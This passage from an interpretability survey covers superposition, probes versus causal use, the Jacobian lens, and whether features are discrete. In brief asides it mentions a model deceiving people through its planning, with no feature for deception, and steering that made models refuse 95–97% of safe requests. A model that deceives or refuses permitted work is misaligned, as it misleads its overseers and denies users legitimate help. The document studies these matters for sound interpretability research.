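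Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs form the code h = f₁ − f₂ from the one-dimensional example. They meet the overlap condition, and if they never occur together, a ReLU recovers them perfectly. So the two conditions can hold for a pair of features even when the network has plenty of unused neurons. The conditions describe how the network stores the features but don't establish why. Someone who claims that features share dimensions because the network has too few must at least show that the packing degree is above 1. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

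### One word with two meanings

A neuron may also seem to have several meanings because a word does. If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers, a researcher might count two unrelated concepts, although the neuron may just be responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens. They compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

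| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money, "bank" of a river |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

They used 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from texts in which people had marked the sense of each word. For each pair of sentences, they compared the MLP activations at the two words. If shared neurons reflected shared concepts, synonyms should produce more similar activations than the same word used in two different senses. The opposite was true in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

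To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this gap by the full range, from unrelated words to the same word in the same sense. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, presumably because the model increasingly uses context to work out which sense is meant. The ratio was already 0.71 for the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the model amplifies the effect, because the ratio rises slightly in the first layer. A simpler reading is that most of the effect comes from giving the model the same token twice.

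They also looked at the neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic. About 57% of the input pairs that activated such a neuron shared a word, though that figure applies only to their set of ambiguous words. Even with SAEs, between 18% and 36% of the latents active on these words still did not distinguish their senses, and a dictionary four times as large gave similar results.

Not all of these latents can be detectors of particular words, as Ait Hou and Hwa suggest. One of their examples was active on 47.5% of all inputs and failed to distinguish the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", so it is too broad to identify either a particular word or a concept.

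Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word identity, and between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the label. They consider this a conservative estimate, but word identity still leaves most polysemantic neurons unexplained. The study shows that some of the evidence usually cited for superposition has another source. It cannot show that superposition is absent, because it compares neurons without identifying any feature directions.

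### How many features a linear readout allows

Some researchers instead argue for superposition from what is mathematically possible. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that others often treat as one. Linear representation is the additive form that Prieto and colleagues assume. Linear accessibility means that one can also read each feature's value along a fixed vector, to within an error of ε. They then ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store n features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most k are nonzero on any input.

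| Decoder | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, exact recovery | on the order of k log(n/k) | not part of the comparison |
| Linear, error below ε | on the order of k² log n | on the order of (k² / log k) log(n/k) |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Its decoder picks the combination of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. The bounds for linear decoders are new. Together, the results imply that going from 10 active features to 20 roughly quadruples the number of dimensions a linear decoder needs but only about doubles the number the nonlinear decoder needs.

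The square comes from the way interference adds up. If k features are active, each may add no more than about ε/k to the error in reading another one. The readout vectors must therefore be very nearly perpendicular to the directions of all other features, and halving the permitted overlap takes about four times as many dimensions. Garg and colleagues show that the feature directions need not be nearly perpendicular to one another. The vector that reads "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the direction that represents "happy", but the directions that represent "cat" and "happy" may overlap. They also show that adding a threshold or an activation function after the linear readout does not help much.

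For a fixed k and ε, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions can roughly square the number of features. Garg and colleagues present this as theoretical evidence for superposition. But they define success differently from Prieto and colleagues, so the same layer can pass one standard and fail the other. Suppose a feature is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise, and a linear readout is always off by 0.1. Garg and colleagues would count this as a success at a tolerance slightly above 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would always give the right answer. But the squared error is 0.01 and the feature's variance is only about 0.001, so R² is about −9.

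Shi and colleagues give a limit for the R² standard. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, a linear decoder's average R² cannot exceed the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. This limit is 0.5 for two features in one dimension, which matches the value in the earlier example, and 0.1 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. By this standard, a layer can hold many more features than dimensions in linear superposition only if the features are correlated, as the months are.

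These bounds show that suitable directions exist, but training may not find them, so none of the bounds is evidence that a particular network uses superposition. Counting more feature directions than dimensions in a layer would show that at least two of the directions overlap, but it would not show whether every feature overlaps another or whether any decoder can recover the features.

Language models can use far more concepts than a layer has dimensions, and people often cite this as evidence for superposition. It makes superposition plausible, but the argument assumes that the model represents those concepts in the same layer and as directions. The model could instead compute some of them only when needed, or store them in a nonlinear code like the onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found.

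The lower bound on the number of dimensions is more useful for refuting claims. A claim that every feature on a long list is linearly accessible in a layer is false if the layer has fewer dimensions than the bound. In practice, calculating the bound requires a value for k and the constants that "on the order of" leaves out.

### Unknown directions

Prieto and colleagues' definition takes the features and their directions as given. In their autoencoders, the features are the words and the directions come from the weights, but Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually lack access to the true features. Researchers must therefore propose which properties the model represents and estimate a direction for each before they can apply the definition.

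An SAE's dictionary is the obvious substitute, but its latents would pass the test almost automatically. If the dictionary has more entries than the layer has dimensions, some directions must overlap, and in practice nearly all will. The SAE's encoder computes the latents' values from the activation, so a decoder that recovers them perfectly must exist. An SAE trained on a network without superposition would give the same result, so passing the test would show only that the researcher had chosen a large dictionary.

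A better test starts from properties that researchers define without looking at the model, such as whether a text mentions each of 10,000 people. They would estimate a direction for each property from labelled texts, then measure how accurately they can use these directions to recover the properties of new texts. They would also have to check that the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its property's value, is close to the actual activation, because the definition assumes this.

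A positive result would show superposition of the tested properties, but a negative one would be harder to interpret because an untried decoder might still succeed. Showing that a large model has no superposition would require a complete list of its features. Researchers can show the absence of superposition only for a named set of properties, in one layer, on one kind of data and for one class of decoders.

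### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

A network that stores features in superposition might also compute in superposition, meaning it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of many sparse inputs, and it learned to compute them in superposition. Computing in superposition is a stronger claim than storing features that way, and it has tighter limits. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. A layer with d neurons can store exponentially many yes-or-no features in d. But if one network design must be able to compute any list of a certain kind, made up of answers to questions such as "are both A and B present?", the list can have at most on the order of d²/log d answers.

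A claim about computation must also include a criterion for success. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer that stores m yes-or-no features, k of them active, from which a network must determine whether both features in each pair are present. As k and m grow, with k much smaller than m, the layer needs about 16k log m dimensions for the average number of wrong answers to approach zero, but only about 8k log m for the probability that all answers are right to approach one. Using the best threshold for the answers instead of a fixed one lowers these figures to about 4k log m and 2k log m. The requirement on the average is stricter because when interference badly distorts the reading of one feature, the answers for many pairs that include it are wrong at once, so a rare failure can add a lot to the average.

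The best-tested claim about computing in superposition concerns a network with 50 neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained it on 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero at any one time. For each input x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection already carried x to the output, so the 50 neurons had to compute 100 ReLUs. The naive solution is to give 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The average squared error is then 1/6 for each ignored function and zero for the rest, or 0.083 overall, and the trained network's error was lower than this.

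The network seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues suspected, however, that its solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Because they could not settle the question, they used a separate term, "compressed computation".

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another way to explain the low error. The network carried its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions were not exactly perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that training this network amounts to training a simpler one, without the residual connection, to output

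ReLU(x) + Mx

Here x is the whole list of inputs, and the matrix M describes the correction for the leakage. The neurons could therefore reduce the error by approximating Mx, a linear task, without computing any additional ReLUs.

For sparse inputs, networks trained with the mixing term M set to zero did no better than the naive solution. If the network's advantage came from computation in superposition, it should have remained without M. Making the entries of M larger reduced the error, until their typical size reached about 0.03.

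They also considered whether the leakage only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it. To check, they took a network trained with the mixing term and continued training it without the term. Its error immediately returned to the naive level.

The test showed that low error does not imply computation in superposition, but it did not fully explain the original network. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from M alone, and these did better than the naive solution but worse than the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the results come from single training runs and have no error bars.

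Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then asked whether a different training objective would produce the behaviour the first network had seemed to show. Heimersheim was also an author of both earlier papers. They removed the residual connection, and with it the leakage, and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error rather than the square used in the earlier studies. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily relative to small ones. One error of 1 adds less to the loss than ten errors of 0.4 when errors are squared (1 against 1.6), but about four times as much when they are raised to the fourth power (1 against 0.256). Ignoring half of the functions completely is therefore a bad strategy under this loss, because it leaves large errors on those functions.

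With squared error, the network still found the naive solution. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 functions about equally well. The researchers measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the functions' errors by the mean error, which gives 1 if half the functions have no error and the other half have equal errors. This ratio was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for five exponents from 2.5 to 8. On the fourth-power measure, the naive solution had 28 times the error of the trained network.

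Low error had been misleading before, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also examined how the network worked. Each input strongly activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the combinations of 10 to 12 inputs. If the combination identifies the input, moving the activation values produced by one input onto the neurons of another should make the network output the second input. This happened for every pair of inputs whose combinations were the same size. The researchers also replaced the weights with a simplified version built from only the list of combinations and three numbers, and its error was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

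These tests support the claim for this network much better than comparing errors could. They also support it better than reading the 100 functions from its activations would have, since many functions can be read even from the activations of random networks. The network computes the functions only approximately. Its outputs are systematically too small, which limits the interference between inputs that share neurons.

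*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) accepts that this network computes in superposition, and describes the dispute as being about which decoding rule a trained network maintains. It is unclear how far the result extends. Language models minimise a loss based on the probability they give to the next token, rather than the square or fourth power of an error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether similar codes arise in networks with several layers, or for functions more complex than a ReLU of a single input.

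## When a network uses a feature

A successful probe does not show that a network relies on what the probe reads, so Lee, Canby and colleagues separate the claim that a network forms a representation from the claim that it uses it. Researchers who test for use by intervening on the network must also decide which effects count as evidence of use.

### Readable features in an untrained layer

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a single layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of its inputs linearly readable. The AND of two yes-or-no features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Each neuron in the layer multiplies every input by a random weight, adds up the results and applies a ReLU. The weights are untrained and equally likely to be positive or negative. The proof requires the inputs to be sparse, meaning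 that only a few are present at once.

In about half the neurons, the weights for A and B have the same sign. The reading for "A and B" is the average activation of those neurons minus the average activation of the others in the layer. The table shows these averages when exactly two features are present and the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Features present | Average where the signs agree | Average where they differ | Difference |
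|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| A and some other feature | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Two other features | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |

When A and B are both present, each neuron adds its weights for A and B. Weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so after the ReLU, neurons whose two weights agree in sign are more active on average than neurons whose weights disagree. When B is absent, its weights have no effect on the activations. Whether they match A's in sign is then random and unrelated to how active a neuron is, so the average activations of the two groups differ only by chance.

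Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives a reading of about 1 when both features are present and about 0 otherwise. Before this division, chance typically shifts the difference by about 0.05 with 1,000 neurons and about 0.005 with 100,000. To keep the error below ε for every pair, the layer needs a number of neurons proportional to 1/ε² times a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. A layer can therefore make far more ANDs readable than it has neurons.

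Other combinations follow from "A and B". For example, "exactly one of A and B" equals A + B − 2 × (A and B), so a linear probe can read it from any layer where linear probes can read A, B and "A and B". Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why another researcher could read arbitrary combinations of this kind from language models.

*Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task, treats the readout as a stand-in for either a probe or the network's later layers. The two differ as evidence because a researcher can always add a probe from outside, whereas the network uses "A and B" only if its own later weights read it out in a similar way. In a random network, no weights have learned to do this. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that a successful probe may be weak evidence of use, even together with a direction that explains 80% of the variance. Their proof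 covers only sparse yes-or-no inputs, and they consider it an open question whether many features of real networks are sparse.

Trained models can also contain a feature without using it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a linear probe for truth in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The SAE latents that best matched the probe's direction overlapped by only about 12% with those on which the model's output depended. Ablating the shared latents flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for an equally large set of latents that mattered only to the probe and 1% for a random set of the same size.

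A probe fitted by ordinary regression can point mostly along an axis that is weakly correlated with the property and on which the activations hardly vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses the weights that such a probe gives to the principal directions, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The weight for each axis is the covariance of the activations' coordinate on that axis with the property, divided by the variance of that coordinate. If half the inputs have the property, an axis with a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.8 with the property gets a weight of 0.04, while an axis with a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.5. The probe then points mostly along the second axis.

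A probe can also mislead researchers about where in a network a property matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B, because the tasks use different words. In interventions, the causal effect came from a single early layer.

### Six levels of claim

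Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The table applies them to the feature "this passage is in Spanish".

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activation contains information about Spanish | Some decoder predicts Spanish better than a rule that ignores the activation |
| Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature accurately | For example, a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.9 |
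| Identification | A method recovers the feature's own direction from activations | The direction found matches the true one, apart from its sign and length |
| Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activation | The model behaves the same when later layers receive the reconstruction |
| Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour by the claimed route | Changing Spanish to French changes the answer, and does so by that route |
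| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account describes how the model computes its answer | It correctly predicts the effects of changes that nobody used to build it |

Suppose 20% of the passages are in Spanish. The best rule that ignores the activation is to guess 0.2 every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.16. A probe that answers 0 or 1 and is wrong about 15% of passages has an error of 0.15. This is enough to show representation, but R² is only about 0.06. For an R² of 0.9, the probe can be wrong about at most 1.6% of passages. The ANDs in a random layer can also meet this standard, so accessibility doesn't imply use.

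Identifying a feature's direction is difficult because a probe can be accurate and still have the wrong direction. If every Spanish passage in the data mentions Spain or Latin America, the probe's direction may combine the language with the place. In a toy network, researchers can compare the probe's direction with the one they built in, but nobody knows the true direction in a language model.

Functional substitution tests a whole list of features at once, so the model can behave normally on a reconstruction that includes a Spanish direction even if that direction contributes nothing. High scores are also weak evidence that a method has found the network's own features, because SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as trained ones on several common tests.

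To show causal deployment, researchers must intervene on the Spanish feature itself. If the model then names French as the passage's language, the feature affects that answer. A mechanistically faithful account must also predict, before anyone runs the tests, whether the model will name a French author, convert a price into francs or continue the passage in French, and how the intervention will affect activations in later layers.

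Shi and colleagues do not claim that each level implies the ones below it. For instance, a later layer may respond to a rough trace of Spanish that no decoder can read with an R² of 0.9. The feature would then affect behaviour without being accessible at that tolerance.

### What philosophers require of a representation

Philosophers of mind have long asked what makes an internal state a representation of something rather than just another cause of behaviour. In machine learning, people call almost any activation between input and output a representation, and *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that this makes the word nearly meaningless. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams and colleagues) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and thereby drive appropriate behaviour.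 It distinguishes the representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, such as the language a passage is written in.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023, all relative to a task. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses this information to perform the task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient:

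- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock. Someone navigating with the map exploits the information about streets, while someone using it to soak up spilled milk exploits neither kind. The map represents the streets and not the ink because only the streets are relevant to what its owner does with it.

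Yetman disagrees with Harding about misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that a traveller who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, even though it is still a map. A map that shows only the highways correctly will also serve a driver who stays on them. Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task, since having a map of a city should help explain every trip there.

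These criteria can help interpret a steering result. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) identified a direction associated with a failure it calls derailing. Adding the direction to the model's activations produced derailing. Removing it at every layer reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead resulted in 19 and 23 derailed responses, although it changed the wording of most responses.

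This is good evidence of a causal role, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. Testing whether the direction carries information would require checking whether its reading predicts which responses will derail. It could represent something about the prompt that tends to derail the model. It could also be more like a command to derail, which Yetman's conditions exclude because they cover only states that stand for how things are.

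Whether the direction can misrepresent a prompt also depends on how we define its content. If it stands for a property of the prompt, adding it to a prompt that lacks the property would be a misrepresentation, because the model then acts as though the property were present. If its content is defined as whatever makes the model derail, it can hardly be mistaken.

The directions for "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network are a stronger case. Anyone can check their content against the board, and both the probes and the interventions succeeded. When researchers flip a disc's owner in the activation, the activation misrepresents the real board and the network's moves reflect the error. An experiment cited by Yetman also suggests robustness. A version of the network trained without a quarter of the game tree still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on the full range of games.

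### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic separated a small part of a concept's representation that the model relied on from a much larger part that had almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a new tool called the Jacobian lens, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that shows how much each entry of a later activation changes when one slightly changes each entry of an earlier one. The lens averages these tables:

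J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(earlier layer, position t)

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Combining J with the output vector for a token gives a direction in the earlier layer. The reading along this direction measures how strongly an activation pushes the model, on average, towards producing that token now or later.

In one experiment, the researchers told the model to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To get a vector for each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They approximated each vector with a combination of 16 lens directions. These combinations accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vectors' variance.

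The researchers used either part of the concept vectors to swap the model's chosen item for another, scaling all changes to the same size. They counted a swap as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs.

| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| The part of the concept vectors made of lens directions | 59% |
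| The remainder | 5% |
| The remainder, with the lens readings held at their original values | 0% |

The last row shows why changing the remainder worked in a few cases. Later layers had sometimes responded to the change by writing the new concept into the lens directions, and the effect disappeared when the researchers prevented this. The direction that held most of the variance therefore had no effect of its own in this task.

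A second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the network changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the lens part of the intermediate concept made the new answer the most likely output 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the concept did so 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when the lens readings were held fixed.

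The variance along a direction is a poor guide to whether the network uses it, because variance does not depend on what later layers read. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with variances of 99 and 1, and the next layer reads only the second. The first neuron accounts for 99% of the variance but has no effect on the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a direction the lens selects can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

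The small-variance directions matter in GPT-2 as well. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that 2 of the model's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after an early layer. When researchers kept only the top 8, which hold about 95% of the variance, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 47 to 3,441. The discarded directions were therefore important, though the model may also use the high-variance ones.

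The lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's output, so their effect on the model's reports is unsurprising. The finding that they also carry intermediate steps absent from the output is more informative. But selecting directions this way can make the lens miss features. Ostrow and colleagues show that it favours directions whose effects are large, steady from one token to the next and similar across contexts. If a direction makes "rugby" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, even if later layers depend on it heavily. Barez and colleagues add that the lens works with single tokens, so a reading of "photo" could be part of "photoperiodism" or another word.

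Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses information about a passage's language. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions while the model processed Spanish passages. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, so the information was present every time, but the model relied on this copy of it only for some of them.

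### What a claim of use must specify

Whether an experiment shows that a network uses a feature depends partly on how large an effect the researcher requires. In the study of derailing, removing the direction cut the failures by 57% in one half of the data and 78% in the other. If the threshold is a 50% reduction, the model uses the direction in both halves. If it is 75%, the model uses the direction only in the second half, and if the behaviour has to disappear entirely, the model uses it in neither. An intervention may also be too small to reveal a feature that the model does use. Hänni and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2's outputs barely change when an activation moves a short distance.

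The range of inputs matters just as much. Researchers would conclude that Claude uses the lens direction for Spanish if they only asked it questions about the Spanish passages, but they would conclude the opposite if they only had it continue them. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so they permit both conclusions. Yetman's broader notion makes it harder to establish that Claude uses the direction. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, and 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Countries worked best and number words worst, so testing only countries would have given a much more favourable result.

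Steering vectors vary in a similar way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that they work better when the differences between the paired activations used to compute them point in similar directions. If steering fails on one input, that doesn't rule out the network using the feature on another. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that a model's output is sensitive to a small set of directions, which changes with the context.

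A claim that a model uses a feature may also require the effect to follow a particular pathway. In the questions with an intermediate step, the remainder of the concept vector changed the answer 28% of the time, so the model sometimes uses the remainder if any effect counts. The figure falls to 6% if only effects that do not pass through the lens directions count.

The lens direction for "spider" might also contain some of the direction for the answer "8", so swapping it could change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing the layers at which swaps took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

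Steering can have a large effect on a behaviour without being specific to it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identified directions along which small changes to an activation most strongly affect a model's output. Steering along them made two models refuse 95% to 97% of safe requests. If "use" means only that steering produces the behaviour, both models use these directions for refusal. But the steering disrupted the models indiscriminately, so the claim would fail a test that also required other behaviour to remain intact.

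Interference makes specificity harder to achieve in superposition. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) shows that edits come closer to their intended result when there is less overlap. Even removing a property completely may not isolate it. Harding argues that one popular erasure method, which repeatedly removes directions that predict a property, cannot distinguish the property from others correlated with it.

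Finally, the researcher must decide whether the altered activation has to be one that the network could produce by itself. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two inputs give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 0). Later layers read only the second neuron, so replacing the whole of one activation with the other changes nothing. Now patch only the component along (0.71, 0.71) from the second input into the first. The activation becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because the second neuron is now active, although neither input activates it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a formula for such effects:

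effect of patching along d = (d · w)(d · m)

Here m is the difference between the two activations and w is the direction that later layers read. In the example m is (1, 0), w is (0, 1), and the effect is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. No direction of length 1 has a larger effect, so a search for the most effective direction would select this one and wrongly suggest that the network uses m. A researcher who accepts only activations like those the network produces would reject this result.

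*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) reduces this risk by editing only along directions in which the vectors naturally vary most, while accepting that relevant information may lie elsewhere. For the concept vectors in Claude, such a rule could exclude the 6% to 7% of the variance that drove the answers and leave only the part that had almost no effect.

### Rules that no part of the system stores

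A network may follow a rule without containing a feature for it. Suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead, scores each position by adding up the values of the pieces and chooses the move with the best result. Its opponents notice that it avoids getting its queen trapped, and they can predict many of its moves from this rule. But no part of the program encodes the rule. It contains only the values of the pieces, the legal moves and the search procedure.

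The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. In explicit representation, by contrast, some part of the system stands for what the system knows. Dennett rejected the assumption that everything a system knows must be explicit somewhere inside it, because that assumption leads to a regress in which something must still apply each stored rule.

Researchers can't easily tell a tacit rule from a feature they haven't found. They may miss a feature because they looked in the wrong layer or assumed the wrong kind of code. A probe may also succeed when the program stores no such rule. For example, one could probably train a probe on the positions the program examines to recognise moves that get the queen trapped, although the program stores no rule about them.

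The two explanations predict different exceptions. The search program will walk into a trap that takes six moves to close, because it looks only four moves ahead. With the usual values of 9 for a queen and 5 for a rook, it will also let its queen be captured if it wins two rooks in return. A stored rule "never let the queen get trapped" would not produce either exception.

They also predict different effects of interventions. Lowering the queen's value to 4 would make the search program risk its queen more readily, and also trade it for a single rook. If a program stores the rule separately, one can delete the rule without changing the program's other exchanges. The tacit explanation therefore predicts that no intervention will remove the one behaviour without changing others that come from the same process. An intervention that did so would count strongly against this prediction, but failed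 attempts would not prove it, however many there were.

Positive evidence for a tacit rule would be an account of the computation that meets Shi and colleagues' standard of mechanistic faithfulness. The account would have to predict the behaviour and its exceptions without containing a variable for the rule. The chess program's code is such an account, but nobody has one for a large language model.

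In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a researcher could easily have mistaken a missed feature for a tacit one. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. Earlier work had already found a representation of line length, which the lens doesn't detect in this task. A researcher using only the lens might have concluded that the model has no explicit count.

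Tacit rules would also undermine the plan to make a model safe by listing all its features. The chess program protects its queen because of how it searches and how it scores positions. If a model deceived people because of how it plans, even a complete list of its features might have no entry for deception.

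## Whether features are discrete

A complete list of features presupposes that features are separate items. Researchers often take this for granted when they call features discrete, a word that runs together three questions:

- Is a feature either present or absent, or does it come in degrees?
- Can one split it into simpler features?
- Does the network have a definite number of features?

Whether a property takes discrete values is a separate question from whether it is a single feature. Temperature varies continuously, but it is a single quantity and counts as one feature. "Red square" is either true or false of a picture, but it can be split into "red" and "square".

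### Features that do not split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave a precise answer to the second question. They let a feature have several dimensions, so that it takes up a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction. To find out whether such a feature splits, a researcher takes only the inputs on which it is active, rotates and shifts the axes in any way, and divides the coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes meets one of two conditions:

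- The parts are independent, so that knowing a says nothing about b, or p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
- The parts never occur together. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has an axis of its own.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. Real activations are too noisy to meet either one exactly, so Engels and colleagues also defined two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b that any rotation achieves. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one part reduces the uncertainty about the other, so it is near zero for independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs for which

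|v · f + c| < 0.1 × (root mean square of v · f + c)

for some direction v and constant c, where f is the feature's value. It measures how many of the points fit into a narrow band.

With 100 equally common breeds on 100 axes, 99% of dogs have a value of zero on the greyhound axis, so the mixture index is 0.99. If points are spread evenly around a circle, the best band holds only about 22% of them. The circle's coordinates also depend on each other, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. A circle is therefore the standard example of an irreducible feature.

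### Dogs and greyhounds

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and its activation is (1, 0, 0) for greyhounds, (0, 1, 0) for poodles, (0, 0, 1) for pugs and (0, 0, 0) for pictures without a dog. "Breed of dog" then splits into three features, one for each breed. But the dot product with (1, 1, 1) is 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else, so the layer also represents "dog" linearly. It is unclear whether "dog" counts as a fourth feature, because it is the sum of the other three. One could also split the same activations into "dog" and two coordinates that distinguish the breeds. When a dog is present, "dog" is constant and therefore independent of those two coordinates. So the definition establishes that the feature splits, but it doesn't determine which features it splits into.

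A different layer might have a fourth neuron for "dog", listed first, so that a greyhound gives (1, 1, 0, 0). If whippets have no neuron of their own, the first layer can represent one only by its resemblance to the known breeds, perhaps as (0.7, 0, 0), and a dog that resembles none of them would hardly register as a dog. The second layer can represent any new breed as (1, 0, 0, 0). If unfamiliar breeds get a full "dog" reading however little they resemble the familiar ones, that is a good reason to count "dog" separately.

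An activation can come in degrees even if the corresponding property doesn't. A dog either is a greyhound or isn't, but the greyhound neuron has the value 0.7 for the whippet.

### Three colours and three shapes

Now suppose a layer has six neurons, one each for red, green, blue, square, circle and triangle. Every picture shows one coloured shape and activates two neurons, each with a value of 1. One can list six features, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination. Each combination has its own direction, such as (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for red squares. The dot product of the activations with that direction is 2 for red squares, 1 for other red shapes and other squares, and 0 for the rest, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out only the red squares.

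Whether the layer uses superposition also depends on whether we count six features or nine. The six directions are perpendicular to one another, but any two of the nine that share a colour or a shape have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If all nine combinations are equally common, the best linear decoder recovers each with an R² of 0.5, while a nonlinear one recovers them perfectly. Under Prieto and colleagues' definition, the nine are in nonlinear superposition at a tolerance of 0.1, and there are more of them than dimensions.

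The definition of irreducibility supports a count of six here, because colour and shape are independent and each splits into three values. But this count depends on the data. If each colour appears with one particular shape 80% of the time and with each of the others 10% of the time, the colour provides about 0.66 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the shape. Colour and shape are then no longer independent, even though the network's weights have not changed.

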